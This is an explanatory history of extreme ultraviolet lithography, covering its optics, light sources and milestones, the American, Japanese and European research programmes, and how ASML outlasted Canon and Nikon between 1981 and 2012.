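# How Long EUV Lithography Took to Create, and How Fast It Could Be Replicated

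## What an EUV machine does, and what counts as having one

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), close to the X-ray range. Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of their most advanced processors and memory chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV scanners, the complete machines that do the printing. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova, 2026) gives the price of an advanced EUV scanner as above €300 million, compared with roughly €50 million for the best scanners of the older type. None has gone to China, because the Netherlands blocked a sale in 2019 under American pressure and export controls have stopped any since. Governments as well as engineers therefore want to know how long a second maker would need, and the answer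 depends a good deal on what counts as having such a machine.

### From mask to wafer

Lithography resembles printing a photograph from a negative. The chipmaker coats a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. The scanner shines light onto a mask, the plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and its optics project the pattern onto the resist at a quarter of its original size. *The world's most complex machine* (Works in Progress, 2026) describes a version in which the light softens the resist, a wash removes the soft parts, and an etching machine cuts into the bare silicon with chlorine or bromine gas. Metal later fills many of the cuts to form the wiring.

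The optics cover a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, so the scanner exposes one such rectangle, called a field, then shifts the wafer and exposes the next. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400B*, the specification of the company's first EUV scanner for volume production, gives a target of at least 125 wafers an hour with 96 fields on each. That is one field every 0.3 seconds, including the time to move the wafer.

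All this produces one layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and making it involves hundreds of steps and can take four months. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within nanometres, an accuracy engineers call overlay. EUV scanners print only the layers with the smallest features. Older machines print the rest, so a chipmaker with EUV scanners still needs a full set of them.

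### How fine a pattern the light can print

A short formula, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the smallest feature that a scanner can print:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA is the numerical aperture, the range of angles over which the optics gather light. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, such as how light falls on the mask and how the resist behaves. ASML gives the physical limit of k1 as 0.25. "Feature" here means the half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next.

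The older method, immersion DUV, uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and keeps a layer of water between the last lens and the wafer. The water lets ASML's lenses reach an NA of 1.35, above the limit of 1 without it. Dividing 193 by 1.35 gives 143 nanometres, and multiplying that by the lowest possible k1, 0.25, gives a resolution limit of 36 nanometres. ASML's data sheet for a current immersion scanner, the TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi, lists a resolution of 38 nanometres, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.27 and leaves very little resolution to gain.

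For EUV, the ratio of wavelength to NA is 13.5 divided by 0.33, or 41 nanometres, which gives a best possible resolution of 10 nanometres at the lowest k1. The listed resolution is 13 nanometres, which implies a k1 of about 0.32. EUV's wavelength is 14 times shorter than that of immersion machines, but its mirrors gather light over a much narrower range of angles than immersion lenses do, which reduces the gain in resolution by a factor of four. A newer ASML series with an NA of 0.55 has a resolution of 8 nanometres.

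While they waited for EUV, chipmakers went below 38 nanometres by using multipatterning, in which several exposures or process steps together produce a single layer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* describes the simplest form, in which the chipmaker divides the shapes of one crowded mask between two or more masks and prints these in turn. Printing and etching twice reduces the pitch by about 30 percent, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*. Other variants need only one exposure and then double or quadruple the lines by depositing and etching material along their edges.

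The method works, but it is slow and expensive, and each additional pass can introduce a defect. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey 2024), a history for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an ASML estimate that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and nine with EUV. ASML has an interest in that comparison, but the estimate is consistent with the statement in *Works in Progress* that one EUV exposure replaces three or four patterning cycles on such a chip.

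### Mirrors in a vacuum

Almost every material absorbs EUV light. A millimetre of ordinary air lets through only about a thousandth of it, so the light has to travel in a vacuum. Glass absorbs it too, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses.

Ordinary mirrors don't work either, because no single surface reflects much EUV light head-on. EUV machines instead use mirrors coated with 40 to 50 pairs of very thin films, molybdenum alternating with silicon, each pair about half a wavelength thick. Each molybdenum film reflects a little light, the silicon lets most of the rest through, and at the right spacing these reflections reinforce each other. Van Gerven (2017), a Dutch technology journalist, gives 74 percent as the theoretical maximum reflectivity for such a mirror and 70.3 percent as the record. According to Es'kin and colleagues, engineers chose 13.5 nanometres because these coatings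 reflect very well at that wavelength, so the light source had to suit the mirrors.

Seventy percent is fine for one mirror. The trouble is how many a scanner needs. Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, counts four in the illuminator, which shapes the beam and directs it onto the mask, and six in the projection optics, which shrink the pattern. The mask is a mirror as well, so the light reflects eleven times on its way to the wafer:

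0.70¹¹ ≈ 0.020, or 2 percent

0.65¹¹ ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 percent

So of every 100 watts that enter, two arrive in the good case and less than one in the other. Laser Focus World's *Multilayer mirrors enable next-generation EUV lithography* puts the share that gets through a whole optical train below 1 percent, so the 2 percent is best treated as an upper limit. Real scanners also lose light in a spectral filter and to dirt that builds up on the mirrors.

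Because losses compound with each reflection, a newcomer whose coatings were slightly worse than the best would have a considerably worse machine. If every surface reflects 69 percent instead of 70, the wafer gets 15 percent less light. At 65 percent, it gets less than half as much as at 70, and the maker would need a source more than twice as strong to compensate. Otherwise, the scanner has to move the wafer more slowly so that enough light accumulates in the resist, which reduces throughput, the number of wafers processed an hour.

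Designers can use fewer mirrors to pass more light, but this can limit resolution. Shintake has simulated a system with two mirrors in the illuminator and two in the projector that would pass 18 percent of the light, with an NA of 0.2 and a resolution of 24 nanometres. *High-NA In-Line Projector for EUV Lithography* (2025) describes a projector with an NA of 0.7 whose twelve reflections would pass 1.4 percent. Its designer expects it to become feasible only when coatings improve.

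### The parts of the system

The light source was the last major problem that engineers solved. It fires a powerful laser at droplets of molten tin and turns them into plasma, a hot gas of charged particles that emits EUV light.

The optics come from the German company Zeiss. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be one millimetre tall, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. Small motors constantly correct the position of each mirror because the light warms and distorts the system.

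The mask is a multilayer mirror with an absorbing film on top, and the mask maker etches the pattern into that film. A tiny flaw in the mask can print on chip after chip and ruin them. A pellicle, a thin transparent film in front of the mask, keeps dust far enough from the pattern to be out of focus.

Two stages carry the mask and the wafer past the light in sync. The wafer accelerates at up to three times gravity, according to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* (2019), and must still be positioned to within a nanometre.

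One EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a photon from a DUV scanner, so the same dose of energy delivers about a fourteenth as many photons to the resist. With so few photons, one spot can by chance get too many and its neighbour too few, which leaves edges rough or stops a contact from opening. Shintake cites a tolerance of fewer than three failed contacts in 100 billion for large-scale logic production.

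A scanner is useless without resist and masks, though neither is part of it. VerWey counts four things in a complete lithography system: the exposure tool, everything needed to make masks, the resist with its processing equipment, and the instruments that measure the printed result.

### What "7 nanometres" means

News reports usually describe chips by their "node", as in "a 7-nanometre chip". Samuel Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* explains that this number once matched both the half-pitch of the wiring and the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current. The two dimensions began to diverge in the mid-1990s. When Intel changed its transistor design at the "22-nanometre" node in 2011, the gates were 26 nanometres long and the half-pitch was 40 nanometres.

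Today a node is the name of a generation of manufacturing process, and each company chooses its own names. For the "5-nanometre" generation, the industry's roadmap listed a wiring pitch of 36 nanometres, or a half-pitch of 18. An EUV scanner that resolves 13 nanometres can print that in one exposure, but an immersion scanner that resolves 38 cannot.

A chip's node also does not identify the machine that printed it. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018 with immersion DUV and multipatterning, and EUV entered commercial use at the same node a year later. A 7-nanometre chip from a Chinese factory is therefore not evidence of a Chinese EUV scanner.

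### The ladder of milestones

Claims about EUV progress are similarly vague. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and the publication The Substrate, discusses a prediction that China will have "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. ASML had tools that would fit that description from 2006 to 2019. A public forecasting question about a "fully functional" Chinese machine has the same problem, because a single prototype might resolve it many years before any factory could rely on the technology.

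Six milestones distinguish these things. The table below gives their dates in the original effort, which come from VerWey except for the last row, which is based on Laser Focus World and the AI Futures Project.

| Milestone | What it requires | When the original effort got there |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light | A source emits light of about 13.5 nanometres, at any power | Before the first image |
| First image | Mirrors project a pattern into resist, over however small an area | 1986, when Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented one |
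| Full-field prototype | One machine exposes fields as large as a real chip needs | An American consortium's test stand, by 2004; ASML's own alpha demo tools, 2006 |
| Pre-production machine | A chipmaker runs the machine on its own premises to develop a process | 2010 |
| Volume production | Chips for sale in large numbers, at acceptable yield and cost | 2019 |
| Fleet | Enough machines, with parts and service, to carry an industry's output | 44 in the field by August 2019, hundreds shipped since |

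The steps differ greatly in how much they prove. Producing EUV light alone proves little, because a laboratory can do it without optics, stages or a mask. Volume production is a much harder test, because a scanner has to expose wafers quickly, with little downtime, for years. VerWey attributes the failure of several rival technologies to these economic demands. The maker's own label is also an unreliable guide. ASML shipped what it called a production system in 2013, six years before the first products made with EUV came out.

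EUV lithography took 33 years to get from the first image to volume production. The AI Futures Project prefers to count from 1997, when the main industrial consortium formed, to 2020, when TSMC began using EUV for its 5-nanometre chips, which gives 23 years. It also counts 14 years to 2020 from a 2006 ASML demo tool and 12 from a 2008 one. Works in Progress gives "over 20 years", ending in 2018. ASML says development took more than two decades, and cites more than €6 billion in research spending over 17 years.

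Each of these figures is valid, but they answer different questions, and the choice matters when using them to predict how long a follower will take. A follower here means a country or company that sets out to build EUV scanners now that ASML has shown they work. A follower that already has a full-field prototype does not have 33 years of work left, and the 14-year figure does not apply to one that has only produced some EUV light.

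The ladder leaves out who makes the machine's parts. VerWey reports that ASML makes only about 15 percent of an EUV scanner in-house and that some 5,000 suppliers provide the rest. The laser comes from the German company Trumpf, the blank plates for masks from AGC and Hoya in Japan, and the resist mostly from Japanese and American chemical firms. An independent EUV capability is the ability to build, supply and maintain EUV scanners fit for volume production without ASML or any of these current suppliers. "Supply" has to include consumables as well as spare parts because, as the AI Futures Project points out, Chinese machines that ran on Japanese resist would still be exposed to export controls.

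By this definition Taiwan has no independent capability, because TSMC makes its enormous numbers of EUV chips with ASML's scanners. A maker that got a scanner working with second-hand Zeiss mirrors might stand quite high on the ladder, but it wouldn't have independent capability either, because it would depend on Zeiss for the next set.

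## From the first images to the EUV LLC prototype, 1981 to 2004

EUV lithography grew out of work on telescopes and microscopes. In 1981 American researchers were investigating whether mirrors could form images with soft X-rays, as EUV light was then called. VerWey records that some of the first tests took place at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. That year Jim Underwood and Troy Barbee published a paper on mirrors made of many thin films, which reflected this light head-on. Earlier X-ray mirrors had worked only when the light skimmed the surface. ASML's own short history, *Making EUV* (Hofman 2022), traces the idea further back, to Russian research in the 1970s.

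### Early images and early doubts

Hiroo Kinoshita came across the Underwood and Barbee paper at NTT in the mid-1980s, while he was looking for a way to focus X-rays onto a wafer. NTT and IBM were then working on X-ray proximity lithography, which needs no focusing because the X-rays pass through a mask held just above the wafer and cast its shadow on the resist. The shadow is the same size as the mask's pattern, so the mask has to be as fine as the chip. Both companies eventually gave up because they couldn't solve the problems of making such masks. Kinoshita could use mirrors to shrink the pattern on its way to the wafer. He tested them and showed his first images to the Japan Society of Applied Physics in 1986. Much of the audience didn't believe he had made an image by bending X-rays.

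The images were also coarse. *EUV Lithography* (Naulleau, 2019) gives their resolution as 4,000 nanometres, while *How ASML took over the world* (Works in Progress) reports that ordinary machines had printed 1,000-nanometre features in the 1970s. Kinoshita's light came from a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator. Researchers can tune its beam to the wavelength they want, but it gives little power. He had shown that the mirrors could form an image, but not yet whether the method could make chips.

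Researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories got a similar reception in 1986, when they proposed to the US government that soft X-ray lasers and multilayer mirrors could become a practical lithography tool. The reviewers were "extremely negative" and argued that silicon chips would never need features of 0.1 micrometres (100 nanometres). Four years later Bell Labs printed patterns down to 50 nanometres, again with synchrotron light. By 2000, according to Photonics Online's *Infineon Joins EUV LLC Consortium for Advanced Lithography Development* (2000), chipmakers were introducing deep-ultraviolet machines meant to reach 100 nanometres, so the reviewers had been wrong about what the industry would want.

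At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, the interest came from laser fusion researchers. One of them, Andrew Hawryluk, told a professor about the group's soft X-ray work in December 1987, and the professor asked whether it was useful for anything. Hawryluk spent the Christmas break writing a 30-page paper on lithography. The audience at a conference the following year was so hostile that he vowed never to speak about it again, but a week later Bill Brinkman of Bell Labs telephoned him. Brinkman then persuaded the Department of Energy to pay for research at Livermore and at Sandia National Laboratories. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), a briefing for the US Congress, traces the creation of EUV technology to these laboratories in the late 1980s, as part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defence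 programme. This account omits Kinoshita, but it shows how much of the early American work depended on defence money.

Progress was quick once funding arrived. Kinoshita published a paper in 1989 on the best wavelengths, masks and resists. By the early 1990s, Sandia and Bell Labs had demonstrated the first system whose light came from a laser-heated plasma instead of a synchrotron. This mattered because a synchrotron is a particle accelerator, and few chip factories would want to build one. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began an advanced lithography programme in 1991. Kinoshita and his colleagues then presented a better two-mirror system, with help from Tinsley Laboratories, an American firm that had worked on the optics of the Hubble Space Telescope.

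X-ray lithography had a poor reputation by 1993, so Rick Freeman, a manager at Bell Labs, suggested renaming the technology "extreme ultraviolet", which sounded like a continuation of the deep ultraviolet methods that already worked. *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile from the international optics society SPIE, quotes the Bell Labs researcher Obert Wood as saying that people immediately jumped on the name.

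### Why a stack of films reflects

All of this depended on the multilayer mirror. Light reflects where it crosses between materials with different refractive indices, but at EUV wavelengths almost every material has an index close to 1, so little light reflects. Molybdenum and silicon are a relatively good pair, with indices of about 0.92 and 1.00. Even so, a single boundary between them reflects a wave only about 4 percent as high as the incoming one. Because a wave's energy is proportional to the square of its height, the boundary reflects only about 0.15 percent of the energy.

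Each pair of films is half a wavelength thick, so light that reflects from the next pair down travels exactly one wavelength further and its crests line up with those of the light reflected above. For 13.5 nanometres, a pair is a little under 7 nanometres thick, and each film is less than 4. When the crests line up, the heights of the reflected waves add, so ten boundaries return a wave about ten times as high as one boundary does, with a hundred times the energy, or roughly 15 percent of the incoming light. The films also absorb light, and after some 40 pairs so little remains that further pairs add almost nothing, which is why the best mirrors stay near 70 percent.

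The same rule shows why the coatings are hard to make. A mirror whose films are all 1 percent too thick, an error of less than a tenth of a nanometre per pair, reflects best at about 13.6 nanometres instead of 13.5. One such mirror would do little harm, but light in a scanner reflects off every mirror in turn, so the scanner can use only the narrow band of wavelengths that all of them reflect well. The films also have to be the right thickness across each mirror's entire curved surface.

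### From a government programme to Intel's money

Intel was the first chipmaker to commit large sums. Its chief executive, Andy Grove, approved $200 million for internal EUV research in 1992, according to VerWey. David Attwood, who led the EUV work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, says in the SPIE profile that Intel's research director, John Carruthers, saw a billion-dollar bet on an industry-wide EUV project as the company's only viable course. In his account, Grove pounded the table in anger, but Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, saw no alternative, and Grove went along. Attwood gives no date, and his account leads straight to the consortium of 1997, so it may concern a later decision than the $200 million.

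In 1994 the Department of Energy began funding a National EUV Lithography Program at Livermore, Sandia, Berkeley and Bell Labs, with advice from DARPA and industry. Much of the work was on mirrors and imaging systems. Teams at Livermore and Sandia also began building the first EUV tool that could align one layer precisely with another.

The Department of Energy was then cutting its budget, and it ended the programme just as the need for a new kind of lithography was becoming more pressing. The industry's roadmap called for one to be in volume production by 2005. Intel paid to keep the research teams together while it looked for partners.

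Intel's decision to fund EUV was not an obvious one. In 1997 SEMATECH, a non-profit consortium of American chipmakers, convened a task force to rank the candidates for the next generation of lithography. The task force ranked EUV fourth, VerWey reports, behind X-ray proximity printing, electron projection and ion projection. The last two send charged particles instead of light through a mask. The specialists had more than a decade of results to judge from, but they did not pick the winner, and none of their top three ever reached volume production of advanced chips.

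### The EUV LLC

Intel, Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) founded the EUV Limited Liability Company (EUV LLC) in 1997. It agreed with the Department of Energy to pay the Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley laboratories $250 million over three years. This covered all of the laboratories' EUV costs, as Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997) reported. Other American companies could join for at least $5 million, and Micron and IBM later did. The energy secretary, Federico Peña, called the deal the biggest investment the private sector had ever made in the department.

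In return, the members got the work of more than 100 researchers and the rights to the resulting inventions. The department kept free use of those inventions for defence. The three laboratories dealt with the companies as a single "Virtual National Laboratory", so Intel had one counterpart for contracts, costs and access.

The consortium divided its work into seven tasks: optics, multilayer coatings, measurement, masks, the light source, photoresist, and the engineering test stand, a prototype that would combine the other six. It gave this first phase three years and expected a commercial machine to take at least three more. It aimed to have a factory-ready system "on the floor in 2004".

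It began with six approaches to the light source, and the members met every six months to compare results and rate the approaches again. Heating tin with a laser, the approach ASML's scanners use today, ranked last at first. This was a second case in which the experts' first ranking was wrong, but this time they had set up a process that could correct it.

### The Japanese and European programmes

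Japan and Europe started their own programmes within a year and, unlike the American consortium, these received government money directly. Japan's ran within the Association of Super-Advanced Electronics Technologies (ASET) and included ten chipmakers and two equipment makers. Kinoshita, who had left NTT for a university, coordinated it. ASET planned nine years of research that would end with commercial machines in the mid-2000s. The first phase covered the exposure system, multilayer masks and resist.

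ASET reported a prototype in 2002 for chips of the "35-nanometre" generation. In the same year Japanese companies, with support from the economy ministry, set up a second body, the Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography System Development Association (EUVA). Canon, Nikon, three makers of light sources and four chipmakers were members. EUVA took over optics and scanners and left masks and resist to ASET. By 2003 the trade press was describing Japan as trying to catch up in a technology that a Japanese researcher had been the first to demonstrate. This was partly because Canon and Nikon had put much of their effort into X-ray proximity printing and electron projection.

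The European programme was smaller. Fred Bijkerk projected the first Dutch EUV images in 1990, and Zeiss hosted a European workshop in 1995. Industrial work began only in 1997, when ASML hired Jos Benschop to start an EUV programme. In 1998 ASML, Zeiss and Oxford Instruments, a British maker of synchrotrons, formed EUCLIDES, the Extreme UV Concept Lithography Development System. Dutch and German institutes for plasma physics, measurement and coatings worked with them.

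*EUCLIDES* (Kaiser and Ockwell, 1999) already reported good results with coatings and mirror blanks. Kaiser and Ockwell had doubled the light reaching the wafer and were comparing laser plasma with synchrotron sources on throughput and cost. They aimed to begin assembling a beta system in 2000. Instead, ASML assigned a small group to build a prototype in 2001 and shipped the first two prototypes in 2006. Kaiser worked for Zeiss and Ockwell for Oxford Instruments, so there was some commercial interest behind their optimism, but the American and Japanese plans of the time were no more accurate. Benschop once predicted volume production in 2006 and has since admitted he was off by 13 years.

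### Who could have a licence

The EUV LLC funded research but had no factory to build scanners. A toolmaker would have to turn the results into a product, and in 1997 the leading toolmakers were foreign. Schacht and McLoughlin put Nikon's share of the world market at 50 percent, Canon's at 29 percent and ASML's at 10 percent. All the American companies together had less than 10 percent.

Because the laboratories belonged to the government and taxpayers had funded the earlier work, American law governed how they chose partners. They had to prefer companies that would manufacture substantially in the United States. With a foreign company, they also had to consider whether its government gave American firms similar access. The department could make exceptions for a partner that offered other benefits, such as investment in American plants or skilled jobs. The EUV LLC's agreement turned these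 principles into a "net US benefit" clause, which required participants to use the consortium's inventions to support manufacturing in the United States.

None of this excluded Japanese companies by name, and in January 1998 the consortium was negotiating with Nikon. Peña held that foreign licensees would have to build in the United States for the first two years. American toolmakers wanted more protection. Dunn's *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question*, a trade commentary from the time, quotes Art Zafiropoulo, the president of Ultratech Stepper, predicting that giving the work to foreign firms would begin to destroy the American lithography business. Dunn thought the chipmakers would not care where a toolmaker came from as long as it delivered on schedule. The chipmakers' supporters in Washington argued that a consortium that paid for the research was entitled to the best supplier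 it could find.

Officials saw an opportunity as well as a danger. The Commerce Department held a forum on a wider American consortium, which it hoped would help the country regain its lead in lithography. It also passed on an industry estimate that the world market for EUV could reach $18 to $25 billion by 2012, though in 2012 no one was yet selling chips made with EUV.

The government did not let the consortium license Japanese toolmakers. The consortium's former head later wrote that its members had not expected this, and that the refusal had prevented robust competition in EUV machines. That is the view of one party to the dispute, but it fits the outcome, since only one supplier remains. The government turned Nikon away and accepted ASML for political reasons. American chipmakers had spent years fighting Japanese rivals, and both sides regarded the Netherlands as neutral ground. The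 clause can't explain the decision, because Nikon could have promised an American factory too. In *National Technology Policy in Global Markets*, Linden, Mowery and Ziedonis (2000) judged the agreement better designed than earlier ones of its kind, but found that it had the usual difficulty of serving political and economic goals at once.

Intel pushed for ASML's admission because it wanted faster progress, and ASML joined in 1999 over the objections of some American officials. It made three commitments:

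- to build a factory in the United States comparable to its Dutch one
- to buy 55 percent of the components of its future EUV scanners from American suppliers
- to share what EUCLIDES had developed

A decade later ASML opened its EUV production halls at its headquarters in Veldhoven, the Netherlands. American sites supply important modules, including the droplet generator for the light source. The German chipmaker Infineon paid $10 million to join the consortium in 2000, although the Commerce Department objected.

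Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) notes that ASML was still developing alternatives to EUV: electron-beam lithography with Applied Materials and Lucent, and ion-beam lithography in a European project. ASML dissolved the electron-beam venture with Applied Materials in early 2001, on the grounds that EUV would serve more generations of chips and that electron beams were too slow.

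By then ASML, the world's second-largest lithography company, was also trying to buy the fourth largest, Silicon Valley Group (SVG), its last significant American competitor. SVG was a traditional supplier to Intel and had worked on EUV optics in the national programme. ASML made its offer in 2000. In March 2001 CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment for security risks, opened a 45-day review, which ASML's *ASM Lithography, Silicon Valley Group confirm CFIUS to conduct 45-day review* (2001) called a disappointing but brief delay. The committee was mainly worried about an SVG subsidiary, Tinsley Laboratories, which had helped Kinoshita ten years earlier. It cleared the deal in May. According to ASML's *ASM Lithography and Silicon Valley Group receive CFIUS approval* (2001), ASML agreed to spend six months exploring alternatives for Tinsley. VerWey describes the result as a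 forced sale.

The purchase made ASML the largest lithography company in the world and put it in a good position to win Intel's business. ASML had already gained access to the American research by joining it two years earlier. Its Japanese competitors had no comparable access, although ASET and the EUV LLC began closer technical exchanges in 2001.

### The engineering test stand

By then the prototype was printing. *System Integration and Performance of the EUV Engineering Test Stand* (Tichenor, Ray-Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2001) describes a machine in two vacuum chambers at Sandia's site in Livermore. In the first, a laser turned a jet of xenon gas into plasma, and mirrors collected the EUV light it gave off. A thin membrane let this light into the second chamber while blocking other wavelengths and stray gas. There, four mirrors with an NA of 0.1 projected the mask pattern onto the wafer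 at one-quarter scale. Magnets held up the mask and wafer stages so they could move smoothly in the vacuum. The team also fitted about 100 sensors for temperature, vibration and light, because it built the machine to learn how such a system behaves.

The mirrors formed a sharp image only within a narrow arc, 24 millimetres long and 1.5 wide. To print a whole chip, the mask and wafer had to sweep through this arc together, with the mask moving four times as fast. In *Lithographic Evaluation of the EUV Engineering Test Stand*, Lee, Tichenor and colleagues (2002) found that a mismatch in speed or direction of more than about one part in 100,000 blurred the pattern. They corrected for both and printed 100-nanometre lines over a field of 24 by 32.5 millimetres, the largest yet printed at high resolution with EUV. The scanned lines looked the same as lines exposed with the mask and wafer stationary.

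The programme's strongest result was its first scanned images, which date from 2001, four years after the consortium was founded. They showed that a source, reflective mask, mirrors and moving stages could work together in a vacuum over an area large enough for commercial chips. The first product made with EUV went on sale 18 years later.

The first set of four mirrors was accurate in figure, the overall shape that determines how sharp the image is, but the optics were poor in another respect. Lee and colleagues give the mirrors' combined figure error as a fourteenth of a wavelength, or about 1 nanometre, which just meets the usual standard for optics whose sharpness is limited by the light itself. Reflection doubles any error in a surface, and four independent errors of equal size combine to twice the size of one, so each mirror can have been off by only about 0.24 nanometres on average,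 roughly the width of an atom.

Finer roughness does a different kind of harm. It scatters light into parts of the image that should be dark, which engineers call flare. The share of light that one mirror scatters is approximately

(4π × roughness / wavelength)²

so the same roughness scatters about 200 times as much light at 13.4 nanometres as at 193. Flare in the first set of mirrors was about 50 percent. A second set, which the laboratories had made to tighter specifications, brought it down to about 20 percent, but commercial optics needed less than 10. By the formula above, four mirrors would have to be smooth to about 0.17 nanometres to get there. Mirrors that were already accurate to the width of an atom in shape were still too rough to make chips with.

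The light was far too weak as well. The first experiments used a 40-watt laser and converted about 0.1 percent of its energy into usable EUV light, or about 0.04 watts. A 500-watt laser and a denser spray of liquid xenon raised this to about 2.5 watts and made exposures up to 30 times faster. Even then, exposing one full field took about four minutes, so a wafer with 96 fields would have taken more than six hours. ASML's first production scanner is specified to expose a field in 0.3 seconds.

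*LPP Source Development and Operation in the Engineering Test Stand* (Goldsmith, Kubiak and Ballard, 2010) gives the builders' goal as enough light for ten wafers an hour, which works out to less than four seconds a field. Running the laser at its full 1,500 watts would have cut the four minutes to perhaps 80 seconds.

The test stand also didn't show that EUV could print anything that older machines couldn't. Its 100-nanometre lines were about as fine as those that deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners were then starting to produce. Researchers at Berkeley used the second set of mirrors with synchrotron light to print features of 70 nanometres and below, but only over small areas. The test stand's numerical aperture (NA) was only 0.1, which limited it to 34 nanometres even at the lowest possible k1, hardly better than immersion DUV. EUV would be worth its cost only with an NA about three times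 as high, which required more and larger mirrors, at least as accurate as the ones that had just proved so difficult.

Some problems appeared only once the parts were running together. Water vapour left in the vacuum oxidised the top layer of the mirrors, but only under EUV light. Adding a little ethanol prevented this but allowed carbon to build up instead. In 2001, Tichenor and colleagues considered the problem manageable, based on short experiments with a weak source. Two years later, the industry's unsolved problems still included the lifetime of the optics, along with source power, flawless masks, protecting the mask from dust, and resist.

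Soon after the test stand was finished, Laser Focus World's *Extreme ultraviolet lithography negotiates remaining obstacles* reported a target of 2005 to 2006 for a commercial machine, slightly later than previously expected. The EUV LLC closed in 2004. It had completed most of its original tasks, but no factory had an EUV machine yet. SEMATECH took over part of the work, mainly on mask blanks, resist and the lifetime of the optics. TRW, which had built the test stand's laser, had become part of the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. Northrop Grumman stopped developing light sources and in 2004 gave its EUV patents and other intellectual property to the University of Central Florida.

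## Why Canon and Nikon stopped and ASML went on, 2001 to 2012

In 2000 Japan still looked like a strong candidate to build the first commercial EUV machine. Canon and Nikon had dominated the market for chip-printing machines since the 1980s, according to NISTEP, a Japanese government institute for science policy. Both companies came from the optics industry and later joined the state-backed EUVA programme. ASML reached first place in sales only in 2002, according to *Opening Up the Semiconductor R&D System* (Higashikawa, 2013), a Japanese study of how the industry chose its lithography. By the end of 2011 ASML was the only one of the three still developing an EUV scanner.

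### Bets on X-rays and electrons

Canon had invested heavily in X-ray proximity lithography, a shadow-casting method that NTT and IBM also tried. The Japanese consortium ASET built an exposure machine for it and an electron-beam writer to make the masks, aiming at 100-nanometre chips. *Overview of ASET PXL and EUVL programs in Japan* (2000) names mask accuracy as the main difficulty. The electron-beam writer placed features to within 10 to 20 nanometres, and later processing distorted the mask by about the same amount. The method has no optics to shrink the pattern, so a 20-nanometre error on the mask is also 20 nanometres on the wafer, a fifth of the width of a 100-nanometre line. In late 2000 Canon announced that it would end its X-ray research the following year. VerWey reports that the company expected this research to give it a head start in EUV.

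Nikon bet on electron-projection lithography, which sends a broad beam of electrons through a mask instead of drawing the pattern line by line. Its resolution was excellent, well below 50 nanometres according to SPIE's *Lithography GROWS UP*. The first full-field machine went to Selete, a research company run by Japanese chipmakers, in mid-2003 (Nikon, 2003).

The problem was speed. A beam with more electrons exposes a wafer faster, but the electrons repel each other and blur the image, so a maker could not have both fast exposure and fine features. Semiconductor Digest reported an expected throughput of 4 to 8 wafers an hour at first and 10 to 20 by 2005, while SPIE gave 20 to 30 for early production machines. By 2004 it was fairly clear that the method would never be fast enough, and Nikon gave it up in 2005.

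EUV prototypes were far slower than that, but only because they lacked light, which a stronger source could in principle supply. Strengthening an electron beam made the image worse. ASML had dropped electron beams four years before Nikon did.

### How water displaced a new wavelength

ASML also took another expensive detour. By 1998 both EUV and electron projection were running late. Higashikawa recounts that Intel then proposed, at a meeting in Japan, to develop scanners using 157-nanometre light from fluorine lasers, an option the industry's roadmap of the previous year hadn't listed. The lenses had to be made of calcium fluoride, a crystal that nobody could yet grow to the required quality. No plastic film stayed clear under the light, so engineers made the mask's dust cover from a quartz plate 0.8 millimetres thick, which had to be as accurate as a lens.

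The schedule was also unrealistic. The earlier move to 248-nanometre light had taken about ten years from the first usable machine to production. The 157-nanometre plan allowed two years, from a full-field prototype in 2003 to production in 2005. Intel dropped out in May 2003. Berniker (2003) wrote in *Intel Skipping Over Lithography Tool Generation* that ASML, Nikon and others had invested billions in the technology.

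Immersion lithography replaced 157-nanometre lithography. Moving from 193 to 157 nanometres would have made features 19 percent finer. The best dry 193-nanometre lenses reached an NA of 0.93, and water raised the limit to 1.35. That made features 31 percent finer with a laser and lens materials that factories already used. Higashikawa credits Nikon with proposing "local fill", wetting only the patch of wafer under the lens, but ASML got most of the business. ASML's *History* dates its first immersion machine to 2003, its first for volume production to 2006 and its first with an NA of 1.35 to 2007.

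Market shares from the trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor show how quickly the three companies separated:

| Market | ASML | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193-nanometre scanners, 2004 | 37.5% | 33.8% | 28.8% |
| Immersion scanners, 2006 | 72.4% | 27.6% | none |
| Immersion scanners, 2011 | 82.0% | 18.0% | none |

Canon's share of the most advanced market fell from more than a quarter to zero in two years. It later stopped making 193-nanometre machines, according to *Canon finds first customer for nanoimprint tool* (van Gerven, 2024).

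### What immersion did to EUV

Because immersion worked so well, chipmakers could wait for EUV. At a conference in 2005, a keynote speaker predicted that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV". That year DARPA ended its advanced lithography programme, after spending about $1 billion on it over 14 years.

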